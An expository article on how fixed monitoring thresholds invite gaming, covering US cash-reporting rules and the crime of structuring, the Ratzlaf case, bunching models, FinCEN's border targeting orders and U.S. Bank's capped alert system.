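# Gaming fixed thresholds in automated monitoring: from split bank deposits to AI agents

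## How a fixed threshold changes the behaviour it measures

A threshold is the number at which a monitoring system changes its response, for example from no report to a report. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, American banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government, so a customer who deposits $12,000 in cash in one transaction triggers a report. The Treasury is considering raising the $10,000 figure, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

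A customer with $12,000 in cash who wants to avoid a report can deposit exactly $10,000, since only larger deposits must be reported, and spend or keep the rest. Another way is to understate the amount. That is hard at a bank counter, where a teller counts the notes, and much easier on a tax return that a firm fills in for itself. Or the customer can split the money, depositing $6,000 this week and $6,000 next week. Splitting puts all $12,000 in the bank and requires no false statement, but in American law, splitting cash to avoid the report is a crime called structuring.

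People can stay on the safe side of a threshold by doing less of the activity, reporting less of it, or splitting it into smaller amounts. The monitor records much the same thing in each case, but only the first response reduces the activity, which is the intended result if the threshold is there to discourage it. When the threshold is meant to identify who is moving large amounts of cash, underreporting and splitting make the records unreliable.

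Strategic classification is the study, within computer science, of how people change themselves or their data when software sorts them by known criteria. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) distinguishes real change from gaming by giving each person true features and perceived features, and the classifier uses only the perceived ones. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold choose manipulation, which is easy but may fail, over real improvement, which is harder but certain to work. This theoretical result fits a pattern that the tax economist Joel Slemrod has described in real taxpayers. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) ranks responses to tax by how readily people make them, with changes in timing first, changes in accounting second, and changes in real activity, such as work and saving,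 last. Slemrod considers much of the evidence consistent with this ranking, though nobody has explained it satisfactorily.

### Why monitoring software runs on precise numbers

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, does so by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, whereas a judge or an official gives a standard its content afterwards by deciding whether what somebody did was acceptable. For example, "report every cash transaction above $10,000" is a rule, while "report transactions that look suspicious" is much closer to a standard.

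*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how precise a law is from when its content is decided. A single national speed limit is a rule, and so is a long schedule of limits for each type of road, vehicle and weather. Monitoring software has usually applied the simplest kind of rule, which contains one number.

Fixed thresholds are easy to apply because comparing each amount with a number takes almost no work, however many transactions there are. The same amount always gets the same result, so the bank and the customer both know in advance what will happen. An examiner can check the bank's work by repeating the comparison on its records, without arguing about what staff should have found suspicious.

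Kaplow's 1992 article argues that one advantage of rules is that people are more likely to act in line with them, because they can learn what a rule requires before they act. The same knowledge lets people game a threshold. Someone who knows that the reporting threshold is $10,000 knows exactly how to comply, and also how much they can deposit without triggering a report.

### How far people will move

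Some thresholds give people little reason to change their behaviour. If income tax rises from 20% to 30% above a certain income, only the income above that level is taxed at the higher rate, so each extra euro is taxed ten cents more. Economists call this a kink. A notch is a threshold at which the total cost jumps. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) defines a kink as a change in the slope of a person's set of choices and a notch as a change in its level.

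Slemrod gives an American example, the Saver's Credit, a tax credit for part of what people put into retirement accounts. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost the couple $600 in credit.

A simple model shows how far such a jump reaches. Suppose that crossing the threshold costs K in total, and that reducing the measured amount costs c per unit. Someone who is d units above the threshold can get back to it for c × d, and gains by doing so whenever c × d is less than K. So everyone within

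K / c

of the threshold moves down to it, and everyone further away stays put.

If K is €20,000, perhaps the yearly cost of a stricter inspection regime, and each euro of reduction costs 10 cents, the band is €20,000 / 0.10 = €200,000 wide. A firm €50,000 above the threshold pays €5,000 to move and saves €20,000. A firm €150,000 above it pays €15,000 and is still €5,000 better off. A firm €200,000 above the threshold gains nothing by moving, and one €250,000 above it would spend €25,000 to save €20,000.

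In the model, each further unit below the threshold costs another c and saves nothing, so everyone in the band moves to the same place and no further. This is bunching, an unusual concentration of cases on the favourable side of a threshold, which economists measure against the smooth distribution they would otherwise expect. Above a notch there should also be a range that people have left, which Slemrod calls a "hole". In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) derive the same pattern for people who want to get above a threshold, such as a minimum credit score. Only those within a fixed distance of the threshold change anything, and they move exactly to it.

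The cost c depends heavily on how people can change the number. Leaving aside other taxes and the value of the free time, earning a dollar less costs the couple with the Saver's Credit about a dollar, so they would give up at most about $600 of income to avoid a $600 loss. If leaving a dollar off the tax return costs them only ten cents in trouble and risk, the band is ten times as wide, at $6,000. Slemrod cites a 2013 study by Ramnath that found significant bunching at the notches of this credit, especially on returns with business income, where taxpayers have more discretion over the figure.

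K also differs between people. Our depositor with $12,000 from the sale of a car may not mind a report at all, in which case K is about zero and there is no reason to move below the threshold. For someone hiding the proceeds of a crime, K may be very high. So the people who move down from furthest above a reporting threshold tend to be the ones the monitor is most meant to detect.

In real data, the hole just above a threshold is less empty than the model implies. Slemrod describes work by Kleven and Waseem on income tax notches in Pakistan, where many wage earners had incomes just above a notch, even though earning less would have given them more money after tax and more free time. The self-employed responded strongly, but most wage earners apparently could not adjust their pay so finely, or did not. K/c is therefore safer to read as the furthest that a well-informed person with control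 over the number would move than as a forecast for everybody.

### When splitting pays

The K/c model covers doing less and reporting less, but not splitting, where the total stays the same and the cost depends on the number of pieces. Suppose a depositor would pay $100 to avoid a report, and each extra trip to a bank costs $10 in time. Ignoring the risk of prosecution, nine extra trips are worth making, and ten deposits of $10,000 bring in $100,000 without a report. The depositor has gone $90,000 over the threshold for $90. Avoiding the report by depositing less would mean keeping that $90,000 out of the bank.

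There is a short test for whether a system rewards splitting at all. Write C(x) for the cost that a person bears when the monitor sees an amount x. Splitting never pays if

C(x + y) ≤ C(x) + C(y)

for all amounts x and y. In words, one large piece never costs more than the two smaller pieces would cost together. If this holds for every pair, it holds for any number of pieces, since one can divide an amount in two again and again.

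A single reporting threshold rewards splitting. Suppose a cash deposit above $10,000 triggers a report that costs the depositor K, and a deposit below $10,000 costs nothing. One deposit of $12,000 then costs K, while two deposits of $6,000 cost nothing. The incentive to split comes as much from the zero cost below the threshold as from the jump at it. If the bank reported every cash deposit, at a cost of K each time, two deposits would cost 2K and nobody would gain by splitting.

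Property tax in Jerusalem is an example of a threshold that rewards splitting. Slemrod quotes the 2010 rates for one zone of the city, which were 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 shekels per square metre, on the whole floor area, for anything larger. The tax on a flat of 200 square metres would be 10,940 shekels a year. The tax on two flats of 100 square metres would total 8,136 shekels, which is 2,804 less. Slemrod has heard that some people buy two adjacent flats, each under 120 square metres, and knock down the wall between them. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have counted the cases.

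The usual fix is an aggregation rule, which adds up related pieces before comparing them with the threshold. For American banks, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* makes several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000, in or out, in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count together, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day. Two deposits of $6,000 on a Tuesday therefore cost the customer K, the same as one of $12,000. Sending a friend with half the money makes no difference if the bank knows whose money it is.

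The repair covers only deposits that the rule defines as "related". Deposits on Tuesday and Wednesday fall on different business days, so they aren't added together and the test fails again. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets a much longer window for cash that trades and businesses receive, requiring them to add up payments over 12 months if they belong to the same transaction or to related ones. A longer window catches more splitting, but someone has to keep the records for longer and decide which payments belong together.

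Another limit is that split transactions can be added together only if someone has information about all of them. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of these reports, once ruled on the case of a customer who sent cash through one agent of a money-transfer company and then, on the same day, took $7,000 to a second agent to wire to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. The test FinCEN quotes in its ruling is whether the financial institution knows that the transactions belong together.

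### Published, hidden, random and graded thresholds

The designer of a monitoring system can also change the threshold itself.

Most legal thresholds are published, fixed numbers, and the K/c model describes them directly. US record-keeping duties for funds transfers begin at $3,000, and regulators withdrew a proposal to cut that figure to $250 for some cross-border transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

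A hidden threshold is just as fixed, but the monitor does not tell the people it monitors what it is. The software still applies it as a rule, but to those people it resembles a standard, because they learn what it required only after they have acted, if at all. Its weakness is that the number does not change. Anyone who learns it, from an insider or by trying different amounts and watching which ones draw a response, can use it from then on as if the monitor had published it.

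A monitor that draws its threshold at random can publish the range and keep only the draw secret. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b, and people must choose their amounts before the draw. Each unit of reduction inside the range then lowers the expected cost by K / (b − a). The reduction is worthwhile only if this saving exceeds c, so a person who cares only about average cost has no reason to reduce their amount once the range is wider than K/c, which is €200,000 with the earlier numbers. A narrower range only shifts the bunching down to a.

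A random threshold can discourage gaming in the way just described only if it is drawn after people have committed themselves. Zuo and Khalili define a random threshold as a probability distribution over possible thresholds, but in their cost formula people respond to each threshold after it is drawn. Their randomization evens out expected costs among similar people, while people near the drawn threshold still move to it.

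*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that randomness in a classifier can help when people respond to the classifier, as it can in games, although it is never a good idea in ordinary classification, where one should always take the best action that the prediction supports. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) adds that randomising has a practical advantage over hiding the classifier, because the designer can disclose the whole mixture of possible classifiers and still discourage gaming. The same paper acknowledges the objection that two people in the same position may get different treatment by luck.

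A random threshold is easy to confuse with a random choice of whom to inspect. If an inspector picks one firm in ten by lot, whatever its size, a firm cannot change its chances by shrinking, so firms have no reason to bunch below a particular size. If the inspector picks one in ten only from the firms above a fixed threshold, the expected cost of crossing it falls from €20,000 to €2,000. The width of the band falls from €200,000 to €20,000, but firms within it still have a reason to shrink below the threshold.

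A graded response removes the jump by making the cost rise gradually with the amount. The law professors Edward Fox and Jacob Goldin call this a sliding scale, under which small changes in circumstances bring small changes in legal treatment (abstract reproduced in Caron 2019, *Fox & Goldin*). If the cost rises evenly from zero at a to K at b, the incentive to reduce the amount is K / (b − a) per unit, the same as with the random threshold, but the outcome doesn't depend on chance. The cost has to rise smoothly across the whole range, because a schedule with steps still has notches. Slemrod describes how the rate of the American credit for child and dependent care falls by one percentage point for every $2,000 of income within a certain range, which creates a series of small notches. He concludes that notches are worse for welfare than smoother schedules unless they have advantages in administrative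 cost or salience, and suspects that governments often choose them because people notice and understand them more easily.

Neither a random threshold nor a graded response necessarily stops splitting. If the range runs from $8,000 to $16,000, someone can split $12,000 into two deposits of $6,000 and avoid any penalty under either scheme. A penalty that grows faster than the amount also rewards splitting, even if it starts at the first dollar. If doubling the amount quadruples the penalty, two halves together draw half the penalty of the whole. A penalty strictly proportional to the amount, starting at the first dollar, removes this advantage. But the monitor then has to respond to every small case, and thresholds often exist to spare small cases, for fairness or to save administrative work.

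## The $10,000 cash report in the United States and the crime of structuring

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 allowed the Treasury to make banks report cash transactions and to set the reporting threshold. In April 1972 the Treasury chose to require reports for transactions over $10,000, according to the history in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The Treasury has never adjusted the figure for inflation, and the equivalent in 2023 would have been more than $70,000.

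A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, even if nobody at the bank suspects anything. The bank checks an identity document and records the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation on the form. It normally has 15 days to send the form to FinCEN, which keeps a database that local, state, federal and foreign law enforcement can search. FinCEN has estimated that a small business without automated systems needs about 24 minutes for each report, although the form itself lists an average of 40.

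The rule that banks must add up a customer's cash transactions over a business day matters a good deal in practice. Of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened in the 2025 fiscal year, 67% had a main subject with at least one currency transaction report (IRS, 2026). In 89% of those cases, at least one report combined several transactions. The IRS does not say how many of these people split cash on purpose, and some would also have had single large deposits on file.

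### How splitting became a crime

A customer who goes to a second bank, or comes back the next day, escapes the aggregation rule. For the first 16 years, no law clearly forbade this. The Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) explains that the Treasury could have required customers to file reports too, but put the duty only on financial institutions. A bank that took in $9,000 did not have to file a report.

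Prosecutors tried to fill the gap with a general law against hiding facts from the federal government by a "trick, scheme, or device". This approach worked against a defendant who had turned about $185,200 in cash into some 21 cashier's cheques (cheques that a bank issues against its own funds), each for less than $10,000 and some in false names. Other appeals courts threw out similar prosecutions because they found that customers had no duty to avoid splitting their cash, or thought that the law covered only some forms of splitting.

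Congress responded in 1986 with section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code. It forbids anyone seeking to evade the reporting requirement from causing a bank to omit a required report or file a false one, or from structuring a transaction. In the Senate committee's example, someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two cashier's cheques of $9,000, at two banks or on two different days, commits the offence only if the aim is to prevent a report. Splitting $2,000 into four lots of $500 is not an offence, because $2,000 would not have triggered a report.

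Only purpose distinguishes a criminal from an innocent customer with an identical bank statement. Whether software can have such a purpose is a harder question. The prosecution must also show that the defendant knew about the report, since nobody can try to evade a requirement they have never heard of. This kind of crime would be very hard to enforce if the threshold were hidden.

### Waldemar Ratzlaf's eight cheques

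On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a blackjack debt of $160,000 at the High Sierra Casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back on the due date with $100,000 in cash and told the staff he did not want a written report of the payment. They explained that they had to report cash payments of more than $10,000, but not payments by cashier's cheque. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks.

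Banks also had to report cash above $10,000, which Ratzlaf learned as he went. He drove to different banks, bought a $9,500 cheque at each, and returned to the casino with eight cheques totalling $76,000. Because each purchase was below the threshold, no bank had to file the report that a single $76,000 cheque would have required.

At some of the banks, Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy two cheques, one for each of them. The cheques would have totalled $19,000, and the couple cancelled when staff said they would have to report the purchase. Because each bank added up the day's transactions, the Ratzlafs had to visit more banks. The government still got no report, since no bank knew what the others had sold. A few weeks later, Ratzlaf also gave cash to three other people to buy more cheques.

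The government never claimed that the cash came from crime. It charged Ratzlaf with structuring, and the judge told the jury it could convict him only if he knew about the banks' duty to report and had tried to get around it. The jury did not have to find that he knew structuring was illegal. It convicted him, and the court fined him and sentenced him to prison.

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion depended largely on the word "willfully", because the act's criminal penalties applied only to a person "willfully violating" it. The definition of structuring already included a purpose to evade the report, so "willfully" would add nothing if it required only that purpose. Lower courts had also read the word to require a purpose to disobey the law when they applied it to other duties in the act. Ginsburg concluded that the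 government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew his structuring was unlawful.

The government had replied that ordinary people do not structure cash innocently. Ginsburg disagreed and gave examples of people who might. The owner of a small business might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks the reports raise her risk of a tax audit. Another depositor might split cash for fear that a report would attract burglars. Ginsburg also pointed to lawful splitting elsewhere. An 1862 law put a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more, and the Court had accepted in 1873 that a person could avoid it by writing two cheques for $10. At the time of *Ratzlaf*, Americans could give someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day without reporting a taxable gift.

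Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent started from the ordinary principle that ignorance of the law is no defence. In criminal law, he argued, acting wilfully usually means knowing what one is doing, and a person who splits cash to evade a report knows that. The earlier decisions did not support Ratzlaf's case either, because they concerned people who had a duty to report, and anyone who knows they have such a duty also knows that ignoring it is illegal. A bank's customer can know about the report without knowing that splitting cash to evade it is illegal, and Blackmun thought that the law required only knowledge of the report.

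He also rejected the comparison with tax. Tax law has many categories and thresholds, partly to influence behaviour, and people who arrange their affairs around them do not defeat its purpose. A currency transaction report exists only to give the government information, and splitting a transaction removes all of it. The dissent seems stronger than the majority on this point. The majority's examples better support a different point, that people with lawful money can have reasons to avoid a report.

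It is hard to know how much the ruling would have hampered prosecutors. Blackmun expected it to make most structuring cases difficult or impossible to bring. Ginsburg answered that juries could infer knowledge of the law from what a defendant did. Notices at bank counters might have made that inference easy. The Treasury had proposed in 1988 that banks tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, but it withdrew the proposal a year later.

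Before the end of 1994, Congress gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully", and removed the section from the older clause that Ratzlaf had relied on to win. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and structured cash to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another federal offence or forms part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The business owner in Ginsburg's example, who makes two trips to the bank each week, now risks a conviction even if she earned the cash lawfully.

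### Suspicious activity reports

Structuring can be prosecuted only if somebody notices it, and currency transaction reports cannot reveal deposits that stay below their threshold. Suspicious activity reports are meant to flag these deposits. A bank must file one on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the cash report. The threshold is $2,000 for money services businesses, which include cheque cashers and money-transfer shops.

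This duty is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because it has no numerical threshold, fixed in advance, for deciding which deposits a customer "designed" to evade the rules. Deposits of $9,500 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday fall outside the daily aggregation rule, but bank staff can still consider all three together and draw a conclusion. The customer never learns whether they did, because these reports are confidential. A customer who splits $28,500 to avoid routine paperwork may therefore be reported as a possible criminal. In the splitting test, C(x) is no longer zero below $10,000 but depends on what the bank notices.

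It is hard to keep the standard from turning into another fixed rule. A bank worried about its examiners has a reason to report every deposit between, say, $9,000 and $10,000, whether or not it suspects anything. If banks did this consistently and customers learned of it, the effective threshold would be $9,000, and anyone who wanted to avoid attention would deposit $8,900. Under guidance that FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued in October 2025, a transaction at or near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some reason to suspect an attempt to evade the cash report. The regulators also confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file.

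The guidance leaves each bank to decide which patterns its software should flag, but it does make clear that closeness to the threshold is weak evidence of structuring. A shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash will make many deposits just under that amount without trying to avoid a report.

### Seizures from lawful businesses

For years the government seized bank accounts on much the same weak evidence. The 1986 legislation that created the crime of structuring also allowed civil forfeiture, in which the government takes the money without having to convict anybody. Ginsburg noted that Congress did not require wilfulness for such forfeitures. IRS agents could find a run of deposits under $10,000, get a warrant and empty the account. The owner then had to decide whether recovering the money was worth the lawyers' fees.

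In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, published a review of a sample of 278 structuring investigations. The money came from a lawful source in 91% of the cases where the source was clear. Its owners included people who ran restaurants, petrol stations and jewellery shops. Agents had usually interviewed them only after seizing the money, so any innocent explanation came too late to prevent the seizure.

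People in the 91% may still have been guilty of structuring, because splitting even lawful takings to evade a report is a crime. The sample also contains only cases that the IRS chose to pursue, so it does not represent everyone who structures cash. Agents may have found it easier to seize a restaurant's account than to trace a drug trafficker's money. But Congress had created the offence mainly to catch people laundering the proceeds of crime, and seizures based on deposit patterns mostly caught other people.

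This result slightly complicates the K/c model, which predicts that the people with the most to hide will go furthest to stay below a threshold. Most of the people below the threshold may still have little to hide, because lawful cash businesses vastly outnumber launderers. If even a small share of those businesses dislike paperwork or fear an audit, they can make up most of the cases found by a search for small, repeated deposits.

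The IRS had already said in October 2014, after press reports about such seizures, that it would concentrate on money from illegal sources. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or if somebody structured it to conceal a different crime. The act also lets owners get a prompt court hearing. It did not repeal the offence, so a person may still face prosecution for structuring lawful money.

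### The dispute over raising the threshold

The Treasury has kept the threshold at $10,000, so inflation has lowered it in real terms every year since 1972. Banks file roughly 20 million currency transaction reports a year. In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year from 2014. It also found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about one in twenty of the reports banks filed over the decade.

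Inflation alone does not fully justify a higher threshold. Americans also pay for much less in cash than they did in 1972, so a $15,000 cash deposit may still be unusual, even though $15,000 buys far less. The decision should depend on how useful the reports of transactions between the old threshold and a new one are, and the best public evidence on that comes from the agency that uses them.

The IRS says its criminal investigators searched the database of bank reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025. Cases that used the reports from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 had a conviction rate of 98% and an average prison sentence of 42 months. The IRS also defends the $10,000 threshold by pointing to the size of the transactions reported. The median amounts on the currency transaction reports used in its investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543, and nearly half of the investigations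 it opened in 2025 had a main subject with a report for less than $20,000.

These figures show that investigators look at the reports, but they show less about how much the reports help. The IRS gives no conviction rate for cases without them. Only 11.7% of its investigations in 2025 began with a bank report of any kind, including suspicious activity reports. In most cases the investigators already had a suspect when they found the currency transaction report. The report may well have led them to an account or helped prove a charge, but the statistics don't separate those cases from the ones in which it was merely on file.

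The medians are also weaker evidence than they seem. Smaller cash transactions are more common than larger ones, so with almost any threshold, most reports would be for amounts not far above it. If the threshold were $30,000, the typical report might be for $36,000, which could equally be called just above the threshold. The medians do show that even a small rise in the threshold would remove a large share of the reports that IRS investigators use, because about half the amounts in them are below roughly $12,500.

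GAO's one in twenty and the IRS's 67% can both be right. Most people who interest investigators have handled enough cash to have a report on file, even though most people with a report will never interest an investigator. Neither agency's figures settle the dispute over whether having reports on most people of interest justifies collecting the other nineteen in every twenty.

A higher threshold would also make splitting easier. Ratzlaf needed eight cheques to move $76,000 without a report. With a threshold of $30,000, he would have needed three. But most of the shopkeepers who now have some reason to keep their deposits small would no longer have one, so banks looking for evasion would have fewer innocent patterns to sort through. It is unknown how far these two effects would offset each other.

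The $30,000 figure comes from the U.S. Senate's *S. 3017* (2025), a bill that Republican senators introduced in October 2025. The Treasury would have to make the change within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill would also raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000, according to MLex's *US Senate Republicans propose raising Bank Secrecy Act reporting thresholds* (2025).

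By the summer of 2026, lawmakers of both parties were pressing FinCEN about the thresholds. Its director, Andrea Gacki, assured members of Congress that they were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department was working on threshold increases that would take account of how long a bank had known the customer, PYMNTS reported. The increases are meant to reduce the burden on community banks.

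Bessent's idea would give different customers different thresholds. A customer's history with a bank is harder to game than the amount of a deposit, because a newcomer can split a deposit in an afternoon but cannot acquire ten years of history. The obvious workaround is to borrow or buy the use of an old account. The $10,000 threshold was still in force that September.

### A much lower threshold on the southwest border

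The Treasury has lowered the threshold for certain businesses near Mexico. Congress gave it the power to do so in 1988, after hearing that launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. FinCEN can order businesses in a chosen area to report smaller amounts for up to 180 days, and can renew the order.

Congress intended these thresholds to be hidden. A business that receives an order may not reveal it without the Treasury's permission. The Treasury explained the reason for secrecy in 1989, in a passage that the Ninth Circuit quotes. Criminals who learned where the stricter reporting applied would "move on to another non-targeted branch".

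In March 2025 FinCEN published such an order. It required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California, an area with more than a million people, to report every cash transaction of more than $200. Three more orders have followed.

| In force | Reports begin at | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | More than $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $1,000 | The same ZIP codes, two Arizona counties and more of Texas |
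| March to September 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas |
| September 2026 to March 2027 | $1,000 | Parts of New Mexico and Texas |

Novedades y Servicios is a small shop in San Diego that cashes cheques, sells money orders and sends money transfers, usually with one person on duty. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000 and so had never filed a currency transaction report. The $200 threshold applied to at least 99% of its transactions. The shop estimated that the reports would take 14 to 17 hours a day, and its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, sued.

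The order was in effect in San Diego for about a week before a court suspended it. In that time, when the shop explained the new requirement to customers, 50 to 60% of them left without completing a transaction. Some feared that their names would go on a list of criminals. Others planned to use a business in another ZIP code, and there was one a five-minute drive away. One customer told Gomez Escobar that a shop outside the covered area had already called him to ask for his business.

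These customers avoided the threshold by going where it did not apply, rather than by doing less, reporting less or splitting transactions. The Treasury had predicted in 1989 that criminals would do this, but nothing in the court record suggests that these customers were doing anything but cashing their wages.

The evidence is thin, however. Judge Kenneth Lee, who dissented, pointed out that the 50 to 60% refers only to customers who heard an explanation, and nobody knows how many others filled in the form and carried on. Some of those who left might have returned once they got used to the requirement. Other businesses in San Diego and Texas reported similar losses, but all these figures come from businesses that objected to the order. FinCEN has not published data showing whether transactions began to bunch below $200 or whether the new reports led to any arrests.

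A $200 threshold also costs far more to run than a $10,000 one, and FinCEN raised it to $1,000 within six months. FinCEN said the September 2025 order was meant to go after illicit transactions "while mitigating burden on legitimate businesses". The higher threshold presumably spares many ordinary wage cheques and remittances.

Unlike the $10,000 threshold, the $1,000 threshold applies to each transaction separately, because the aggregation rule covers only totals above $10,000. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which explain the March 2026 order, give the example of a customer who cashes a $950 cheque and exchanges $950 in foreign currency in the same visit. The business need not report either transaction. Someone could therefore move $9,500 in a day through ten $950 transactions and stay below both thresholds. The same document shows that a fee can determine whether a report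 is required. A business need not report cashing a $1,010 cheque if the customer receives $990 after the fee, but it must report selling a cashier's cheque if the customer pays $990 for it and a $20 fee, all in cash.

Splitting cash to evade a border order is a crime under section 5324, as is splitting it to evade the $10,000 report. Detecting it depends on the businesses. FinCEN's March order, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), encourages them to file suspicious activity reports on customers who try to evade the $1,000 threshold, but these reports are voluntary when the total is below $2,000. The businesses are often small shops competing for the same customers.

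In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against the $200 order by two votes to one. The majority held that FinCEN had probably made a general rule while calling it an order, and so should have asked for public comment first. It also held that FinCEN had probably acted unlawfully by ignoring the cost of compliance. The government's only evidence on costs was a draft memorandum dated only "March XX", with its analytic plan blacked out. Judge Lee dissented because he thought the shop had not proved that it would go out of business, but he conceded that the shop might well win on the law. None of the judges had to decide whether a lower threshold helps to catch launderers.

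FinCEN reissued the order on 2 September 2026 with a $1,000 reporting threshold and without California or Arizona, which are both in the Ninth Circuit. The new version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), covers ZIP codes in five counties in Texas and three in New Mexico, and runs until 1 March 2027. FinCEN says the reports will give investigators leads on drug cartels and the laundering of their money.

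The covered areas are now more continuous than the original 30 ZIP codes, since the list for El Paso County alone has more than a hundred, so anyone who wants to avoid a report should have to drive farther. But courts in San Antonio and El Paso have exempted the businesses that sued there, according to the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), so customers may still find a shop without the $1,000 threshold inside a covered county. The institute's lawyers represent those businesses and Gomez Escobar. Another challenge was still before the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, when FinCEN reissued the order. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reported that at the November 2025 hearing, Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod called the choice of places "random" and said FinCEN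 had not picked ZIP codes five minutes away.

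## Automated monitoring at U.S. Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia

A suspicious activity report usually starts with somebody noticing a pattern. A large bank has too many accounts for its staff to review them all, so software makes the first selection. The *Complaint* (2018) filed by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York against U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, describes how one such system worked.

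U.S. Bank ran two tools on a commercial product called SearchSpace. The first, Security Blanket, scored each transaction once a month for how unusual it was for that customer, then added up the scores for each account or customer. The second was a set of 22 rules, which the bank called Queries, each meant to detect a particular sign of suspicious activity.

Suppose a café deposits about $3,000 in cash every Friday. Another $3,000 deposit would score close to zero, while three $9,500 deposits in a week would score much higher. A rule against repeated deposits just under $10,000 would match those three deposits in any account, including that of a jeweller who has made similar deposits for years.

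A high enough score or a match with a rule produces an alert. An investigator then reviews the account and decides whether to file a report. Accounts below the alert threshold get no such review, however close they come to it. Branch staff can still refer a customer who worries them, but they see only what happens at the counter.

The law sets a public $10,000 threshold for cash reports, but each bank chooses its own alert thresholds and hides them from its customers.

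### The alert cap at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank fixed the number of alerts that Security Blanket could produce each month, as the software's vendor had recommended. The software flagged the highest-scoring accounts until it reached that number. The bank allowed 1,500 of these alerts a month in 2004 but only 500 by 2009, although it had grown. If it had instead reviewed every account that reached a score it considered worrying, the number of alerts would have risen and fallen with customers' behavior.

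Under a cap of 500, an account produces an alert only if fewer than 500 others have a higher score, so the threshold depends on how other customers behave. If an account scores 70 in both March and April, an investigator will look at it in March if 400 accounts score higher, but not in April if 600 do, even if the customer has done exactly the same things in both months.

The threshold also rises when the bank grows. If one account in 2,000 scores above 70, a bank with 800,000 accounts has 400 above that score, and a bank with 1.2 million has 600. U.S. Bank was growing while it cut the cap, and both changes pushed the threshold up.

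A cap makes the number of alerts useless as a measure of suspicious activity. If money laundering doubled, the system would still produce 500 alerts a month, and a manager looking at the monthly total would see nothing unusual.

A moving, hidden threshold is hard for a customer to game precisely. In theory, someone with many accounts could make some look very strange to push the others below the cap. The government's case contains no sign that any customer tried this or even knew about the cap.

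One argument for the cap is that investigators' time is limited, and if a bank can review only 500 accounts, it makes sense to choose the 500 with the highest scores. In internal memoranda, the bank also justified cutting the number by saying that its rules were better than Security Blanket at finding suspicious activity, so investigators should spend more time on alerts from the rules.

But the bank limited those alerts too, by capping the number from the six rules that usually produced the most. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. These figures come from the same office's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as true.

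Ranking accounts by score can help a bank decide which ones to review first, but it cannot show how many are worth reviewing. U.S. Bank chose how many to review based on the size of its staff. For much of the period it had between 25 and 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main regulator, repeatedly warned it against basing its monitoring on staffing levels.

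A new head of anti-money-laundering work arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket cap. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds. Other customers could no longer move these thresholds, but staff had chosen them to keep the old workload of about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The caps on rules stayed until 2014.

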